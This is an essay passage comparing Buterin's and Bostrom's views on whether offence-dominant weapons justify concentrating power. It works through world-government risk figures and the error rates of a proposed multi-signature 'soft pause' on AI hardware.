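Buterin wants many people to have powerful technology so that nobody can dominate the rest, whereas Bostrom's remedies give a great deal of power to a few. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that power has to be concentrated if attackers have a large advantage. Threats of retaliation can keep the peace among a few actors but not among thousands, and defences are assumed not to work. Someone must therefore get the most powerful AI first and keep everyone else from building the weapons it makes possible. According to the essay, this will probably be the governments of the United States and China.

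The essay also suggests that most people might live well under such a monopoly. Advanced AI would create so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life with a tiny share of it. A reader replied that many people have a stronger urge to dominate others than to help them. The reader argued that ordinary people gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they will lose those rights if they can no longer threaten anybody. The reader concluded that cheap weapons that favour the attacker are good.

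That conclusion depends on weapons having local effects. A peasant with a musket could threaten a knight who deserved it without endangering the next village. Someone with a contagious virus can threaten a tyrant only by threatening everyone, including the tyrant's victims. Spreading weapons may have checked the powerful when the weapons' effects were local, but it is a poor check when each weapon can harm the whole world. It is safer to spread things that protect people or help them organize, as Buterin mostly proposes.

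Concentrating power in a world government has the opposite fault, because there would be no other state to correct it. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, and stopped when the army of neighbouring Vietnam drove them from power.

The danger from individuals can, in principle, be compared with the danger from a world government. Ten thousand capable people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, create a risk of about 1 per cent a year. A world government that stopped all of them would make the world safer only if its own chance of a catastrophic error or permanent tyranny was below 1 per cent a year. If it stopped nine in ten, the limit would be 0.9 per cent. There has never been a world government, so nobody has evidence of how likely one is to fail in these ways, and people's views on this probably depend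 mostly on how much they trust authority in general.

Dividing control among several parties might avoid the worst of both. Bostrom mentions surveillance systems that work only with the permission of several independent parties. According to ChainCatcher, Buterin has proposed something similar for emergencies, a "soft pause" built into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. In one version, the chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a new permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not use it to favour one country.

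The number of signatures required greatly affects how often each kind of mistake happens. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly. If all three must sign, they will wrongly let dangerous systems run only 0.1 per cent of the time, but at least one of them will wrongly stop the world's AI 27 per cent of the time. If two signatures are enough, each kind of mistake happens about 2.8 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the bodies judge independently. If one government could put pressure on all three, or all three believed the same false report, the chance of a mistake would be 10 per cent.
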